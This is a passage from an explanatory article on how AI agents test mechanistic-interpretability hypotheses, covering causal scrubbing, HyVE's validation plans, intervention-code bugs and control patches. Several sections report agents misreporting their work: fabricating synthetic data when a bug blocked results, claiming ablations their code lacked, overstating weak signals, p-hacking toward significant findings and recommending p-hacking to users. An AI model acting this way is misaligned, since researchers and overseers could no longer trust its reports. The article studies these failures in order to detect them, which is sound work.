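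The score still depends on which pairs are chosen. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the theory behind the method does not specify which interventions to evaluate. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes the extreme case, in which every pair uses the same input as both base and source. Each patch then restores the activation already there, so IIA equals the model's ordinary accuracy. An agent that chose such pairs could report 100% without learning anything about the component.

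A low score is ambiguous too, because either the algorithm or the alignment could be wrong. In the early work, researchers had to choose which alignments to test and could miss a real structure if they chose the wrong ones, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes as a clear limitation. A later method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and uses training to find the alignment. An agent using it would still have to write the algorithm.

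A stated algorithm can be compared with specific alternatives. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares nine candidates, from simple word-pair statistics to more elaborate learning rules. For each candidate, the researchers found an eight-dimensional part of the residual stream that predicted the algorithm's output. They then patched that part from one sequence into another and checked whether the model's new output agreed with the algorithm's. A prose explanation such as "the model learns the statistics of the sequence" would fit several of the nine.

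### Letting the hypothesis choose the patches

In the method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), whoever runs the test does not choose the individual patches. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a second graph of the simpler computation that explains it, and a mapping from nodes in the second graph to nodes in the first. An agent would have to supply all three, along with a dataset and a measure of performance, but it would not have to specify what activation represents a mark of 1.

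The hypothesis then determines which activations the test may replace with activations from other inputs, which is called resampling. If an activation corresponds to a node in the simpler graph, the replacement can come from any input on which that node has the same value. If the hypothesis leaves out a part of the network, the replacement can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes as many replacements as it can in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

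While the running-fraction model reads c, x, a, x, a test could replace the MLP's output at position 2 with its output there on any sequence that has "x" in second place, and its output at position 3 with its output there on any sequence without "x" in third place. Unused components would receive activations from a random sequence. The model's output should stay at 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4. This tests "binary" more thoroughly than HyVE's patches did, because it repeatedly swaps "a", "b" and "c" for one another. It doesn't test "position-invariant", because each replacement comes from the same position in another sequence.

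Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One claim named three attention heads and the checks they perform, such as whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Two more claims described where those heads get their information. On a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, the first claim alone scored 93% and all three together scored 72%. The more detailed hypothesis permitted more replacements, so it had more ways to fail. An agent that only tried to maximise the score could do so by giving vague explanations.

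The score can also guide improvements to a hypothesis. Redwood Research studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A simple hypothesis about them recovered 35% of the performance. After several revisions, including one that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%.

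Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The program uses this number, but the hypothesis is that it ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random, with these results:

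- In half of the cases, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter of the cases, −1 replaces 1. The total falls by 2, which cancels the program's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.

The average error is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 0) + (¼ × 4) = 2, the same as before. The false hypothesis appears to explain the program's performance completely, even though half of the individual answers have changed. Random labels would give an average error of 6, so the hypothesis doesn't pass the test just because the program is useless.

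Comparing the error on each input separately would reveal this problem, which is called cancellation. It is more likely when the model makes many mistakes, because a replacement can then improve some answers while spoiling others. The same researchers also scrubbed a program that added four digits correctly, so no replacement could improve its answers. They tested all 24 possible orders of addition as hypotheses, and orders that differed more from the true one scored worse. The running-fraction model should be similarly accurate, but naturally trained language models often are not.

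Even without cancellation, scrubbing can't distinguish two methods that always produce the same result. If a hypothesis treats sorting the list as a single step, it passes no matter which sorting algorithm the network uses. Scrubbing also can't determine which of two features a component detects if the two always occur together in the data.

### What agents write at present

No published agent appears to output a complete hypothesis in either form. Haklay and colleagues' agent ends with a short prose description of the component and a summary of the main evidence. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent attaches tests, scores and a record of the process to each explanation, but the explanation is still a sentence. HyVE's validation plan consists of named fields filled with prose. Its Python code is precise, but it specifies only one experiment, not the algorithm that would predict the results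 of others. In the replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), the research agent gets its hypothesis from the prompt rather than formulating one.

Two systems that are not agents come closer. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a network to take a description such as "the country of a city" and select which tokens, and which part of their activations, to patch. In its example, patching from "I love Paris" into "Vienna is in" makes the target model output "France". However, the description names only a single concept and does not describe an algorithm.

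In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the other direction, rewriting a trained transformer as an equivalent program in RASP, the family of small programming languages used for the running-fraction program. They then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. For small transformers that also handle inputs longer than those in their training data, the result is often short and readable. The method does not use a language model to produce or test the program, and the evidence so far covers only small models trained on algorithmic and formal language tasks.

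An agent that can write intervention code could presumably also write a three-line program, run it on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The preference for prose extends beyond interpretability. *EvoSCM* (2026) finds that systems that generate scientific hypotheses generally express them in natural language instead of as causal models that a computer can run. Using natural language makes it harder to predict what an intervention should do, or to trace a failed prediction to the assumption behind it.

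Even with a formal hypothesis, the agent would still have to design experiments, and agents seem to be weak at this. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tested 13 models over 3,802 attempts to discover cause and effect in artificial systems, where knowledge of the subject couldn't help. It attributed 94.5% of their mistakes to how they designed the experiments and the rest to the conclusions they drew from the results.

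## Tests that check less than the explanation says

After stating a hypothesis, an agent can easily choose an experiment that is too weak to test it fully. To find out how often HyVE does this, Khan and colleagues asked two raters to score its validation plans for soundness, meaning how directly the planned experiment tests the stated hypothesis. A plan can be sound even if the hypothesis is wrong or the code later crashes.

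A plan scored 2 if it targeted the key prediction and distinguished the hypothesis from similar alternatives. It scored 1 if it was relevant but indirect or incomplete, and 0 if it didn't test the hypothesis at all. The examples below lost points for different reasons.

### Showing only that a component matters

One plan that scored 1 was for testing the attention head in the running-fraction model. HyVE hypothesized that the head reads the "is x" marks from the first MLP, attends to earlier positions, and writes an output that encodes the running fraction. It planned to run the model on sequences with different fractions, mean-ablate the head, and measure how the difference between the normal and ablated outputs changes with the fraction.

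This experiment can show that the model needs the head, but not how the head weights the positions. Take the sequence c, x, a, x, with marks 0, 1, 0, 1, and two possible heads. One gives every position equal weight and the other gives each "x" three times as much weight as any other letter. (The numbers here are only an illustration, and they ignore the start token.) At the last position, the heads compute these averages:

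equal weights: (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

triple weight on "x": (0 + 3 + 0 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 1 + 3) = 0.75

The head's average could be 0.75 even though the model correctly outputs 2/4, because a later step could convert the average back into the true fraction. If the average is a, the formula a / (3 − 2a) does this for every sequence, turning 0.75 into 0.5, for example. A model with the second head and this correction would give the same answers as a model with the first head and no correction.

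The table shows the result of the mean ablation for four-token sequences, with the head's average output taken over the five rows.

| Number of "x" in four tokens | Head's average, equal weights | Head's average, triple weight on "x" | Normal minus ablated output, equal weights | Normal minus ablated output, triple weight and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
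| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

In both models, the difference must rise by 0.25 for each additional "x", because the normal output is the running fraction and the ablated output never varies. The last two columns differ only by a constant, and the plan measures how the difference changes, so either head would produce the result HyVE predicted.

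An agent may fill this gap with a guess. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a partly correct description of this head includes the claim that it attends more strongly to "x" positions. The head's attention is actually uniform, and the planned ablation could not have exposed the mistake.

The agent could test whether the head's attention is uniform by overwriting its weights at the last position with 1/4 each and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the weights were already equal, the output would stay at 0.5. In the other model, the head's average would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and the correction would then turn that into 0.5 / (3 − 1) = 0.25. Even without a correction, the output would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

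Since the explanation predicts no change under equal weights, the agent would need to check that forcing triple weight on "x" does change the output. It would also need to leave out the start token. If it spread the weight over five positions instead of four, and the start token had a mark of 0, the average would be 2/5 and the agent would reject a true explanation.

Reading the attention weights would take even less work, and HyVE has functions for this. A three-to-one ratio between weights would be obvious. Here, a simple observation is more informative than a badly chosen intervention, although it wouldn't show that the output depends on those weights.

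Mean ablation also doesn't test where the head gets its information, since it removes the head's output whatever the source. The interchange intervention from the first section does test this, by adding a mark at position 1. If the head used some other signal for "x", the new mark would not change its output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws the same distinction for whole circuits. It describes ablation as a test of whether a behaviour needs the circuit, and causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as ways to test a hypothesis about the circuit's mechanism.

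### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another of the benchmark's models detects spam keywords. Given "Hi", "offer", "free", it outputs "not spam", "spam", "spam". Its first MLP checks each token separately against the keywords. HyVE observed that this MLP's activations were high and stable across positions and dominated by a small set of neurons. It then hypothesised that the MLP aggregates features from previous tokens to detect position-specific spam patterns.

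HyVE planned to patch the MLP at spam positions, mean-ablate neuron 31, and look for a drop in performance. Performance would probably drop, because the MLP does detect spam keywords. But the same drop would occur whether or not the MLP used previous tokens, so the plan would not reveal that the hypothesis is wrong about previous tokens.

To test the aggregation claim, the agent could change "offer" to "Hi" and record the MLP's output at "free" before and after. If the output stays the same, the MLP isn't passing on anything about the earlier word.

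The aggregation claim had no support in HyVE's observations either. Khan and colleagues therefore rated the hypothesis as only partly grounded, meaning that only part of it followed from the agent's own observations. An agent has more reason to test a detail that its observations don't support, but the plan included no test of the aggregation claim.

### Testing a different claim

Some plans don't test any part of the hypothesis. One target model multiplies each number in a list by the list's length, so 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18. The first MLP computes the length at each position. HyVE observed high activations, with different neurons most active at different positions, and hypothesised that the MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token.

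The agent planned to mean-ablate the three most active neurons and test whether neuron 84 had a causal effect. This could show that some neurons matter, but not whether the MLP transforms tokens. Khan and colleagues rated the plan unsound and the hypothesis ungrounded.

The hypothesis was also difficult to test because it was so vague. Almost any MLP applies a non-linear transformation to its input, so the claim needs to specify what information the MLP takes from the token. The agent could then distinguish it from the true role with two patches at position 1, where the model normally outputs 2 × 3 = 6:

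| Source of the MLP's output at position 1 | Output if the MLP supplies the length | Output if the MLP supplies a transformed token |
|---|---|---|
| The list 5, 4, 6 | 6 (same length) | Changes (different token) |
| The list 2, 4 | 4 (length is now 2) | 6 (same token) |

The two explanations predict different results for each patch: one predicts that the output will change, and the other that it won't. Ablating individual neurons doesn't distinguish between them, because both predict that damaging the MLP will hurt performance.

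A plan can also score 0 because its expected result would count against the hypothesis. For example, an agent might claim that the first MLP marks every "x" but expect erasing a mark to leave the running fraction unchanged.

### Using a correlation instead of an intervention

Without HyVE's imposed workflow, Claude Code often skipped the intervention. It relied on observation in 12 of its 31 tasks and on the examples alone in 4.

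An agent can describe the task well from examples without explaining the circuit. Anyone who sees that c, x, a produces 0, 1/2, 1/3 might guess that the model computes a running fraction of "x", but the examples don't show which component marks the letters or how the head averages them.

Observation can even point to the wrong components. Khan and colleagues examined three late MLPs in the Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, using 99 prompts that the model answered correctly. They used the logit lens to measure how often each MLP's output ranked the correct answer in its top five. They also zeroed each MLP's output and measured the model's accuracy.

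| MLP | Correct answer in the logit lens's top five | Model accuracy after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| Layer 29 | 39.4% | 100% |
| Layer 31 | 56.6% | 99.0% |

An agent that relied on the logit lens alone would pick layer 31 as the most important of the three and dismiss layer 20, even though layer 20 is the only one whose removal does much harm. Zeroing the other two one at a time doesn't prove that they do nothing, because backup components may make up for their loss.

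Gemini 3.1 Pro made this kind of mistake as HyVE's backbone on the Llama circuit. Khan and colleagues found that it often treated logit lens readings and positional patterns as causal evidence. An agent can carry out the required intervention and still base its explanation on other evidence.

Readers of an agent's explanation therefore need to know which evidence supports which subclaim. For example, a sentence in the closing summary by Haklay and colleagues' agent could be based on the logit lens, attention patterns or patching. An agent may also report an experiment it never ran. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes agents that claim ablation studies their code doesn't contain.

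### How often HyVE's plans fell short

The human ratings cover 17 components from 10 tasks, with one plan per component for each of the four backbones. The raters, computer science graduate students, did not know which model had written each plan. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two raters' scores. They also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score plans from the whole benchmark, and again used the lower score. The last column gives the grounding of HyVE's hypotheses on the same 17 components. All scales run from 0 to 2, and the results date from June 2026.

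| Backbone | Plan soundness, human raters | Plan soundness, language model judges | Hypothesis grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

Claude's average of 1.24 across 17 plans corresponds to 21 points out of a possible 34. Each plan can lose at most 2 points, so the 13 lost points mean that at least 7 plans got less than full marks from at least one rater. The same calculation gives at least 3 plans for GPT-5.4, 5 for Gemini and 11 for Qwen.

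The models did better on hypotheses. For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations and one followed partly. Only 7 of Qwen's 17 followed fully, because it tended to add details such as roles for particular neurons. Khan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models have more trouble with validation than with forming hypotheses.

That conclusion depends on comparing two scores produced in different ways. A single author rated grounding, while soundness is the lower of two people's scores. Taking the lower score reduces the average by half the raters' average disagreement. If the raters differed by an average of 0.46 points on GPT-5.4's plans, taking the lower score would explain the whole 0.23 gap between its grounding and soundness. Explaining Claude's gap of 0.70 would require an average disagreement of 1.4 points on a two-point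 scale. The conclusion is therefore much safer for Claude than for GPT-5.4.

The raters did disagree quite often. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Khan and colleagues used a version that counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 0 and 2. For plan soundness, kappa was 0.46 on 110 plans by GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 0.37 on the 68 plans by all four backbones. The same two raters reached 0.80 and 0.83 on descriptions of the components' roles.

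One likely reason is that raters can compare a role description with a reference answer, but to rate a plan they have to think of alternatives that the experiment should rule out. A rater who thinks of a head that favours "x" will give the mean ablation plan a 1, while a rater who doesn't might give it a 2. The previous section described a similar difficulty with the first MLP, where the plan tested all of the shortened hypothesis but only part of the full one.

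Kappa can also be low when people mostly agree. Suppose two people each approve 90% of plans. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agreed on 86%, kappa would be only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) switched to a different measure for this reason in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where most of the analyses passed review. This is probably not the main reason for the low kappa on HyVE's plans, because the average scores suggest that ratings varied a lot across the four backbones.

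With agreement this low, small differences between models mean little. Gemini's lead over Claude is 3 points out of 34, and a few changed ratings could reverse it. GPT-5.4's 17-point lead over Qwen is harder to dismiss. The language model judges produced the same order, although GPT-5.4 was one of the judges and their agreement with the human scores was also moderate (0.44 on the 68 plans). Khan and colleagues decided not to make soundness an official metric of their benchmark.

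To measure weakened tests with less reliance on opinion, researchers could build a version of a small model in which one subclaim is false, such as a running-fraction model whose head favours "x", and run the agent's planned experiment on it. If the experiment still gives the predicted result, it doesn't test that subclaim.

### Whether agents weaken tests on purpose

The ratings show that the plans were incomplete, but they don't show why. HyVE's prompt may be part of the reason. It lists mean ablation among the appropriate methods and specifies one to three sentences for each field of the plan. A backbone can follow these instructions and still propose only one mean ablation for a hypothesis with three subclaims.

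Two features of HyVE also make it less likely that its backbones weaken tests to get a favourable result. The backbone writes its first validation plan before it has any intervention results, so it can't have chosen the plan because the results looked good. Its prompt also includes an instruction to refute the hypothesis when the evidence is ambiguous. A backbone could still prefer an easy test to a demanding one, but showing this would require evidence that it had considered the demanding test and avoided it.

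Goodfire reports behaviour that looks more deliberate. It says that the interpretability agents it has used are "biased toward optimism". When a bug blocked the real results, an agent might take what Goodfire calls a deliberate shortcut, generating synthetic data and justifying this by saying that the figure would show the expected trend. Other agents called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal" or emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Goodfire gives no rates for any of these behaviours.

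The measurements come from statistics, where researchers study p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses and reporting one that gives a significant result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data from an employment programme with 2,000 participants that had no effect on anything. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. When asked for a compelling, defensible finding, four frontier agents each reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

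Ordinary exploration could produce rates like these. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured 6 and 12 months after the programme. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The prompt also encouraged the agents to explore the data. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that looking at the data before choosing what to test can produce favourable results even if the agent isn't deliberately looking for them.

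They also developed a way to detect this selection without knowing what the agent intended, by rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data and comparing how often it chooses the same analysis when the result is favourable and when it isn't. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was significant, so an agent's account of its own restraint is weak evidence that it was restrained. On data about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was significant, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

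Researchers could run a similar experiment on interpretability agents. They would give the same agent the same hypothesis, with either the real result of a failed test or a result altered to show success, and compare the experiments it proposes next. If it proposed weaker tests only after failures, that would be evidence of selection, but not of intent.

Agents may also favour a belief they have been given. Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same data and questions but opposing beliefs, such as that immigration increases or reduces support for welfare. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged, and their choice of which model to report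 widened the gap. On the immigration question, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views.

HyVE's backbone also starts with a position, because it designs the test for a hypothesis it proposed itself. Whether this affects its choice of experiment is unknown, but the statistical result suggests that a weakened test could be hard to recognise from the report alone. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, including some that reached opposite conclusions, and most of the human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 they checked.

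Selective reporting is easier to detect with the logs and code than from the paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used a language model to detect whether automated research systems had tried several methods and reported only the best. With only the paper a system produced, the model caught 32% of such cases and was right 53.5% of the time overall, close to chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and was right 70% of the time.

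Sometimes the pressure comes from the user. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), experimenters want positive results, and in a number of sessions an agent helped by recommending p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The agent seems more likely to have been trying to satisfy a request than pursuing an aim of its own.

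Not every study finds a preference for positive results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the logs and code from two research projects run by agents, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with marketable claims but abandoned them for negative results. Some collaborators argued that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, and that this was similar to cheating.

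## Errors in the intervention code

An agent must turn a sound validation plan into a working program before it can get any evidence. Much interpretability code uses TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for reading and changing a transformer's activations. Khan and colleagues built HyVE's helper functions on it.

### From plan to program

The earlier patch erases the mark on the second letter of c, x, a, x by copying in the first MLP's output from c, c, a, x. It should change the outputs from 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

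HyVE's backbone doesn't have to load the model, because the environment already contains it, along with two useful functions. `tokenize` converts letters into the form the model reads and puts a start token in front of them. `decode` converts the model's raw outputs back into fractions. A program for this patch could be:

```
name = "blocks.0.mlp.hook_post"
base = tokenize([["c", "x", "a", "x"]])
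source = tokenize([["c", "c", "a", "x"]])

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)

def patch(activation, hook):
    new = activation.clone()
    new[:, 2, :] = cache[name][:, 2, :]
    return new

logits = model.run_with_hooks(base, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
result = {"outputs": decode(logits)}
```

The first run saves (caches) the activations on the source sequence. The function `patch` is a hook, which runs when the model reaches a named point and can read or change the activation there. The first line uses the name that the benchmark's Hugging Face page gives for this MLP. The second run uses the base sequence with the hook attached. The last line stores the outputs in a dictionary called `result`, which HyVE requires in every call. To get the normalized effect, the agent would also need the outputs of an ordinary run on each sequence.

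### How often the code runs

Khan and colleagues measured the share of the backbone's Python calls that ran without an error. They also ran HyVE three times with each backbone on 31 of the tasks, which together contain 55 components. Both sets of results date from June 2026.

| Backbone | All 84 tasks | Three runs on 31 tasks (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
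| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 ± 0.00 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.62 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 ± 0.07 |

Results changed little between repeated runs, except for GPT-5.4. The choice of tasks mattered more. Gemini and Qwen did much worse on the 31 tasks than on the full benchmark, even though Khan and colleagues chose those tasks to have roughly the same mix of components. Qwen ranked above GPT-5.4 on one set and below it on the other, so only Claude's lead looks secure.

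Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes. The agents got the shape of a tensor (an array of numbers) wrong, misused a helper function or TransformerLens, or miscounted positions because of the start token. Sometimes they left out the `result` variable, which makes a call fail even if the experiment worked. An agent can also misuse TransformerLens just by getting a name wrong, since the library has two naming schemes. The same point in a model is `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` in one and `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` in the other.

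GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans but the least reliable code. Khan and colleagues measured the effect on convergence, which is the share of the 163 components for which HyVE supported one of its three hypotheses. Claude converged most often, and GPT-5.4 converged least often of the three proprietary models. Qwen also left many components unresolved.

They attribute GPT-5.4's low convergence to failed code, but crashes spread evenly over its calls would not be enough to explain it. If each call failed independently with probability 0.48, all five calls in a validation stage would fail only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). So either the crashes cluster, perhaps because the backbone keeps misusing the same function, or one working run is often too little for a verdict. In that case, the agent would refute hypotheses it had not finished testing, because it is instructed to refute when the evidence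 is ambiguous.

Some of GPT-5.4's unresolved components may also result from stricter test plans, since a demanding test is harder to code and should reject more false hypotheses. Counting the refutations that followed a successful run would help separate the two explanations.

### Errors that return a plausible number

A mistake that crashes the program is easy to notice. For example, if a program tries to hook the separate outputs of attention heads while the setting for them is off, TransformerLens stops it with an error message that names the setting. Other mistakes produce no error message. A small change to the program above would cause such a mistake.

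Suppose the agent leaves out the line `return new`. The hook still runs and makes a patched copy of the activation, but the copy goes nowhere. A Python function without a return line gives back the value `None`, and according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook that returns `None` leaves the activation unchanged. The outputs stay at 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and the normalized effect is 0, as if nothing used the MLP's signal. HyVE's backbone has instructions to refute a hypothesis when the effect is absent, so it would probably reject a true one. (If the hook had edited `activation` directly instead of a copy, the patch would have worked even without the return line, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.)

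Now suppose the return line is there but the agent writes 1 instead of 2 for the position. Python counts from 0 and the start token comes first, so index 1 is the first letter and index 2 is the second. HyVE's environment makes this mistake easier to make because `decode` leaves out the start token by default, so the second letter's fraction is at index 1 of the decoded outputs while its activation is at index 2.

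With index 1, the program patches the first letter, which is "c" in both sequences, and again nothing changes. With a different source sequence, the same mistake can change the outputs in a misleading way. This table gives the predicted outputs for each index when the source is x, a, c, c:

| Index patched | Base token | Source token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 |
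| 1 | c | x | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| 2 | x | a | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| 3 | a | c | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 |
| 4 | x | c | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |

An agent that is trying to erase the second letter's mark expects 0, 0, 0, 1/4. If it patches index 1, it adds a mark to the first letter, and the fractions rise instead of falling. All the outputs in the table are possible running fractions, so none of them looks like the result of a bug.

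According to the TransformerLens notes in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), off-by-one position errors usually come from the start token, which the library adds to text by default. A tutorial, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, patches the surname in a sentence about someone named Alex Hart. The surname is at position 5 only because the start token is at position 0. Someone who counted the first word as position 0 would patch position 4, which is the first name. That patch would do nothing, because the tutorial's two prompts are identical up to the surname.

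An ablation from one test can also affect a later run that is supposed to be normal, because hooks attached with `add_hook` stay in place until the program removes them. HyVE's calls don't share variables, so a leftover hook can only affect runs within the same program. The risk is greater for an agent working in a notebook.

All of these programs would count as having run without error. Claude's 0.93 is therefore an upper limit on the share of its calls that worked as intended, and the true share could be much lower. The error classes cover only failed calls, so they include a start-token mistake that stopped the program but miss one that patched the wrong letter.

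Goodfire has seen agents make the opposite mistake of interpreting a bug as a breakthrough, such as by accepting a "miraculous" accuracy of 100%. In the patching program, decoding the source run's outputs instead of the patched run's would give a normalized effect of exactly 1. An interchange intervention whose predicted output differs from the outputs for both sequences would expose this error, because the source run couldn't produce the predicted output.

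### Control patches

Goodfire points out that a software agent can check its work against unit tests, while research results have no equivalent. Intervention code can still be partly tested, because some patches have a known correct result regardless of what the component does.

One way to check intervention code is to patch a component with its own value from the same input, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the program may be reading from one position and writing to another, or using activations from the wrong run. This check can't detect a hook that is missing its return statement, because a hook that does nothing also leaves the output unchanged.

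Another control replaces the whole residual stream after some layer with its value from the source run. Everything later in the model reads from the stream, so the patched run must reproduce the source run's outputs, with a normalized effect of 1. The TransformerLens documentation includes a short example of this kind of patch. If the hook function is missing its return line, the outputs stay at their base values and the control fails. The agent has to reuse the hook function from the original experiment, since a newly written one might not contain the bug.

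Replacing the stream at every position doesn't test whether the code uses the right index, however. To test the index, the agent can take two sequences that differ in one letter and patch only that letter's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The rest of the network then has the same input as in the source run. If the source is c, c, a, x and the agent patches into c, x, a, x, patching index 2 must give 0, 0, 0, 1/4. If the code patches index 1 by mistake, the outputs don't change, and the agent can detect the error.

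The controls catch different mistakes in this example:

| Mistake | MLP patched with its own value | Whole residual stream patched | One letter's embedding patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hook returns nothing | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Index 1 instead of 2 for both reading and writing | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Reads from index 1 but writes to index 2 | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The embedding control misses the last mistake because index 1 of the source also holds a "c", so copying from the wrong place gives the right letter. A source with a different letter at index 1 might reveal the mistake. On models this small, all three controls would take little time, and an agent could run them in the same program as the experiment without using another of its five attempts.

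Errors in the intervention code matter most when an experiment finds no effect. HyVE's effects of 0.97 and 0.99 for the first MLP are evidence that its hook worked, since a hook that changed nothing would have given 0. But when HyVE ablated a single head in the Llama circuit, accuracy did not fall, and a broken hook would have produced the same result. HyVE later ablated three heads together and accuracy fell further, which makes a broken hook less likely.

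No published agent seems to require such controls. HyVE doesn't prompt its backbone model to run a control patch, although the model could add one. Goodfire uses a second model as a critic to review an experiment during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcripts. A critic can find mistakes that no one designed a control for, but it might miss a missing return line, which the residual stream control would catch whenever the patch should change the output. Control patches don't help when the code doesn't contain the experiment, as with the claimed ablations that *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes.

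### Helper libraries and restricted interfaces

Khan and colleagues suggest preventing errors with richer helper libraries and more constrained functions. Some such libraries already exist for human researchers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced circuitry, a package that handles TransformerLens hooks and activations for the user. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides one library for finding, viewing and intervening on circuits of features, because the earlier tools for these steps were complex and spread across several libraries.

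*Circuit Oracle* applies a similar idea to agents that answer questions about a target model by following a graph of how features influence one another. The agents use tools made for each task, such as one for steering features. On three safety-related tasks, they did about as well as or better than methods that didn't use the graph. This suggests that agents can do useful work with specialised tools, but the comparison doesn't show how many coding errors the tools prevented.

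Helper functions alone do not prevent errors. GPT-5.4 failed on nearly half of its calls even with HyVE's ready-made functions. The design of the functions also matters. For example, a patching function that accepted "second letter" instead of an index could account for the start token automatically, and one that wrote the hook itself would never omit the return line.

But each restriction also rules out some experiments. A function that always reads and writes at the same position would prevent the last mistake in the table, but it would also prevent testing whether the first MLP's signal is position-invariant, which requires copying an output from one position to another. A function that patches only component outputs can't run the test for uniform attention, which requires overwriting the head's attention weights.

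Khan and colleagues' own experiments on Llama-3-8B give an idea of what an agent would miss if it could ablate only one component at a time. Three heads can carry the third number to the final position. Zeroing the second of them, L15H31, lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 98%, so an agent might conclude that the head hardly matters. The picture changes when the heads are removed cumulatively:

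| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| L15H3 | 74.7% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | 41.4% |
| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | 12.1% |

As a compromise, agents could write their own hooks while the library automatically runs the control patches and reports any that fail. Agents could still ablate several heads together or copy activations between positions, and a "no effect" result would come with some evidence that the intervention had taken place.

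## How agents decide whether an explanation passed

After the intervention code runs, the agent must decide whether the resulting numbers support the explanation. HyVE's backbone outputs "support" or "refute" with two or three sentences of reasoning. If the verdict is "refute", it must also name the claim that the result contradicts.

### The verdict rule

The backbone should answer "support" if the results are consistent with the hypothesis and the effect of the intervention matches the prediction. It should answer "refute" if the results contradict the hypothesis or are ambiguous, or if the effect is absent, reversed or inconsistent. There is no numerical threshold, so the backbone decides how small an effect must be to count as absent.

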